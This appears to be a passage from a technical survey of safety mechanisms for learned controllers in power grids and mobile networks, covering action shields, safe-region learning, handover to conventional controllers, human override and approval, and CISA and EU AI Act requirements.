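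In simulations with recorded gaming traffic, SafeSlice reduced violations of the delay limit by up to 93% and average delay by up to 83%, depending on the comparison. An agent with the same reward but no safety layer exceeded the long-run limit in all four types of test. An agent trained with a Lagrangian method did well only when traffic and limits resembled those in training. These results are good evidence for checking actions during operation as well as penalising delays in training.

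The main weakness is the predictor, whose typical error was 4.42 milliseconds, while the limits for gaming were 10 and 5 milliseconds. If errors followed a bell curve of that width at every delay, a division with a predicted delay of 4 milliseconds would exceed the 5-millisecond limit 41% of the time. A safety margin of one typical error would allow only divisions with predicted delays below 0.58 milliseconds. The real errors are probably smaller at short delays, and Nagib and colleagues report that a perfect predictor would have performed only slightly better, though they omit the figures. However, they suggest that the predictor's error explains why SafeSlice did worse after they tightened the limit.

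The published algorithm also does not specify what to do when the network is so overloaded that every division of resources among slices is predicted to break a limit. A designer would have to add a default, such as protecting the most important slice first.

### Learning which settings are safe

SafeSlice needs a predictor before deployment. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, start without one and learn from the network itself which settings are safe. They count a setting as safe if the network meets its specification with probability at least $\delta$, and they aim to find a set of settings that, with probability at least $\alpha$, are all safe.

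The method begins by collecting data from the network without changing anything. Correlations in these data could be misleading. For example, if staff add processors whenever traffic is heavy, extra processors will appear to cause delays. To avoid such errors, Hammar and colleagues used their knowledge of the equipment to draw a causal graph, a map of which quantities influence which others. It has 220 variables and 367 links. With this graph, past records alone are enough to calculate the effect of changing some settings.

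A Gaussian process then estimates the probability of meeting the specification for each setting. The method accepts a setting $u$ if

$$m(u) - \kappa(u) \ge \delta,$$

where $m$ is the estimate and $\kappa$ is a margin for uncertainty. It tries the accepted setting that promises the most information for its cost, observes the result, updates the estimates and repeats. The set of accepted settings gradually grows.

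Hammar and colleagues tested this method on real 5G software running on two servers, with virtual radio links. In one test, they looked for safe values of a threshold that decides when a crowded cell hands a phone to a neighbouring cell. A week of earlier records covered the threshold's whole range, so the method needed almost no unsafe trials and was about ten times as efficient as a version without the causal step. In another test, the records covered processor allocations only between 0.6 and 1.0 cores, while the permitted range was 0.3 to 3. The causal step then helped little, and the method made several unsafe trials. An operator with varied records would gain much more from the causal step than one whose settings have hardly changed.

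The guarantee was also modest. With $\delta$ at 0.8 and $\alpha$ at 0.7, an accepted setting could break the specification up to 20% of the time, and there could be up to a 30% chance that the set included a setting that broke it more often. The proof also assumes that the network's behaviour does not change over time. In a simulation where rising load kept shrinking the safe set, unsafe trials rose from about 6 to 20.

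Hammar and colleagues intend the finished set to limit what learned controllers can do, but they have not yet run a controller within it. The approach suits settings that operators can test briefly with little harm. It would suit substation layouts poorly, because testing a bad one could cause a blackout.

### Handing over when queues grow

The strongest guarantee among these systems comes from a conventional controller that takes over from the neural network. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) studies networks in which data packets wait in queues with no maximum length. A neural network tends to act badly in situations unlike its training, so if it lets the queues grow longer than any it was trained on, its next actions may be worse and the queues may grow further.

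Their remedy is a limit $q^*$ on the total number of waiting packets. The agent draws actions from its learned policy while the total is below this limit, and a controller with a proof of stability chooses the actions when the total is above it. For a base station serving several users, this controller is MaxWeight, which multiplies each user's queue length by the current capacity of that user's link and serves the user with the largest product.

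The proof uses a function $\Phi$ that grows with the queues. Above the limit, the conventional controller makes $\Phi$ fall on average, and faster the longer the queues are. Below the limit, the learned policy may do anything, but only a finite number of packets can arrive in one step, so $\Phi$ can rise only by a bounded amount. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \mid s_t\right] \le -(1 + q_t) + B\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in S],$$

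where $q_t$ is the total queue, $S$ is a finite set of states and $B$ is a constant. Adding up the steps shows that the average queue stays finite in the long run. The argument never uses the learned policy's probabilities, so it holds for an untrained agent that acts at random. An engineer can therefore let the agent explore on the real network.

A finite average can still be large, and the proof gives no limit on how long any one packet waits. The proof also requires the network to have enough capacity for its traffic, since no controller can stabilise an overloaded network.

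To choose $q^*$, Wigmore and colleagues first run the conventional controller alone and estimate the queue length above which it reliably shortens the queues. In a network with four users, the estimate was 44 packets before they smoothed the data and 22 after. If the limit is too high, the proof still holds, but the agent can spend more time in poor states. They raise the limit gradually during training.

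In simulations of four small networks, two learning methods without a handover to a conventional controller failed to stabilise the queues on three of the networks. The methods with a handover outperformed both these and the conventional controllers. This is the best case for a learned policy in network control because the conventional controller guarantees stability and learning reduces the delay.

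### Fallback, override and rollback

Power grids have no controller like MaxWeight with a proof that it can recover from any state. An operator could use a conventional controller as a fallback, such as the one Krame Kadurha and colleagues wrote for the 2026 grid challenge, but would have to hand over control while recovery is still possible. If protection disconnects an overloaded line after 15 minutes and the fallback needs 10 minutes to relieve it, the operator has to hand over control within 5 minutes of the overload starting. The trigger for the handover should not depend on the learned policy's action probabilities, because they do not measure safety.

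An override lets a person stop the agent or replace its action. It works only if staff notice the problem, can still operate the network by hand and know which program to stop. The last condition is hard to meet in mobile networks because, as Lu and colleagues point out, several independently developed applications may control the same resources and issue conflicting actions.

Rollback returns the software or settings to an earlier version. Lu and colleagues list rollback and monitoring during operation among the things a learned policy needs before it can run in a production network. Rollback works well for antenna tilt, since restoring the old angles largely restores the old coverage. It is much less useful after a cascade of failures on a power grid, because reloading an earlier policy does not restart the generators. ReGuard's rules and a staged rollout mean that operators need these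 measures less often, but do not replace them.

### Official guidance and EU law

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is advice and has no legal force of its own. It recommends that operators

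- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop;
- make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the non-AI system takes over;
- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines;
- test on separate equipment before moving to production, and obtain from vendors the ability to switch AI features off.

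The guidance warns that problems with an AI system in active control can escalate before staff notice them. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, which would weaken the fallback that the guidance requires. Regular practice without the AI would help. CISA sets no numerical failure rate or response time, so each operator has to choose its own thresholds.

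The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further because it is law. It treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must keep logs and let people oversee it effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. A grid agent that prevents overloads would plausibly count as a safety component, but it is less clear whether one that only reduces costs would.

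The Act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this category. Operators should check which date is in force before making plans.

### Human approval and the time available

Whether a person can approve each action depends mainly on how often the agent acts. A grid agent makes 288 decisions a day. If an engineer needed two minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 9.6 hours. An agent that acts only when a line is close to its limit, like Dogoulis and Cordy's, would need approval far less often, but at the times when the engineer is busiest.

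SafeSlice makes 864,000 decisions a day, so nobody can approve them individually. Hammar and colleagues describe two kinds of controller in modern mobile networks, one that works on a time scale of 10 milliseconds to a second and a slower one that works on a scale of seconds to minutes. People could approve some of the slower controller's decisions, but for the faster one they can approve only the limits, the fallback and each new version of the policy.

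| Decision | Typical interval | What a person can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Grid layout | 5 minutes | Individual actions, if requests are infrequent |
| Slower mobile-network settings | Seconds to minutes | Some actions, or a permitted range |
| Division of radio capacity | 0.1 seconds | Limits, fallback and policy version |

Even five minutes can be too short for an engineer to judge an agent's proposal independently, because the engineer would need to test it in a simulator, as engineers do today with remedies they choose themselves. If the program supplies simulated results for the proposal, for doing nothing and for one alternative, the engineer can compare them quickly. Without these results, engineers may approve proposals without checking them. In Malik's outage tests, the check vetoed the single-level policy 23.6 times in 158 steps, or about once every 33 minutes. A person doing the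 same job would have had to catch each of those proposals during an emergency.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. Doing nothing by default may let a line trip, so a fallback controller is often the better choice on a grid. No approval procedure would have been fast enough for a cascade like that of April 2025, which lasted about 90 seconds. Automatic protection has to handle such events, and the engineer's role is to keep the grid secure beforehand.

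When a policy is stochastic, an engineer must approve the particular action that the agent has drawn, and the program must store that action and carry it out unchanged, because consulting the policy again might produce a different one. If the agent simply draws again each time an engineer rejects a proposal, a tired engineer may eventually accept a rare and harmful action. It is better for the program to present a short list of checked options once. The program should also repeat its safety check just before acting, because the grid may have changed while the engineer was deciding.

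### What runs in live networks

None of the trained policies in these experiments controlled a live public network. Malik, Dogoulis and Cordy, both Ericsson groups, Nagib and colleagues, and Wigmore and colleagues report results from simulations. Hammar and colleagues used real network software, but with artificial traffic and no reinforcement learning agent in control. DeRAN came closer to live use by controlling real phones, but only 14, on an indoor network.

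As of late 2026, almost all the published evidence for these safeguards comes from simulators, and it does not include how often a shield or handover fails on a live grid. Vendors and network companies may be running trained policies on live networks without publishing the details.

AI documented in operation mostly predicts or advises. GridOptions suggests remedies to grid engineers, who decide what to do. CISA describes predictive models that detect equipment faults and forecast maintenance needs, and notes that some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and balancing loads. Load balancing comes close to control, but a fixed predictive model inside a conventional controller does a much narrower job than a policy that chooses among thousands of grid layouts.

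CISA describes language models as used mainly in business systems, where they may work on data exported from the control network. It recommends sending data out to AI systems so that they need no permanent access to that network. Lu and colleagues cite research proposals in which a language model sets the strategy for a mobile network and a faster controller carries it out. An operator who tried this could prevent the language model's randomly sampled outputs from acting directly on the equipment by limiting the model to settings that the faster controller checks before use.
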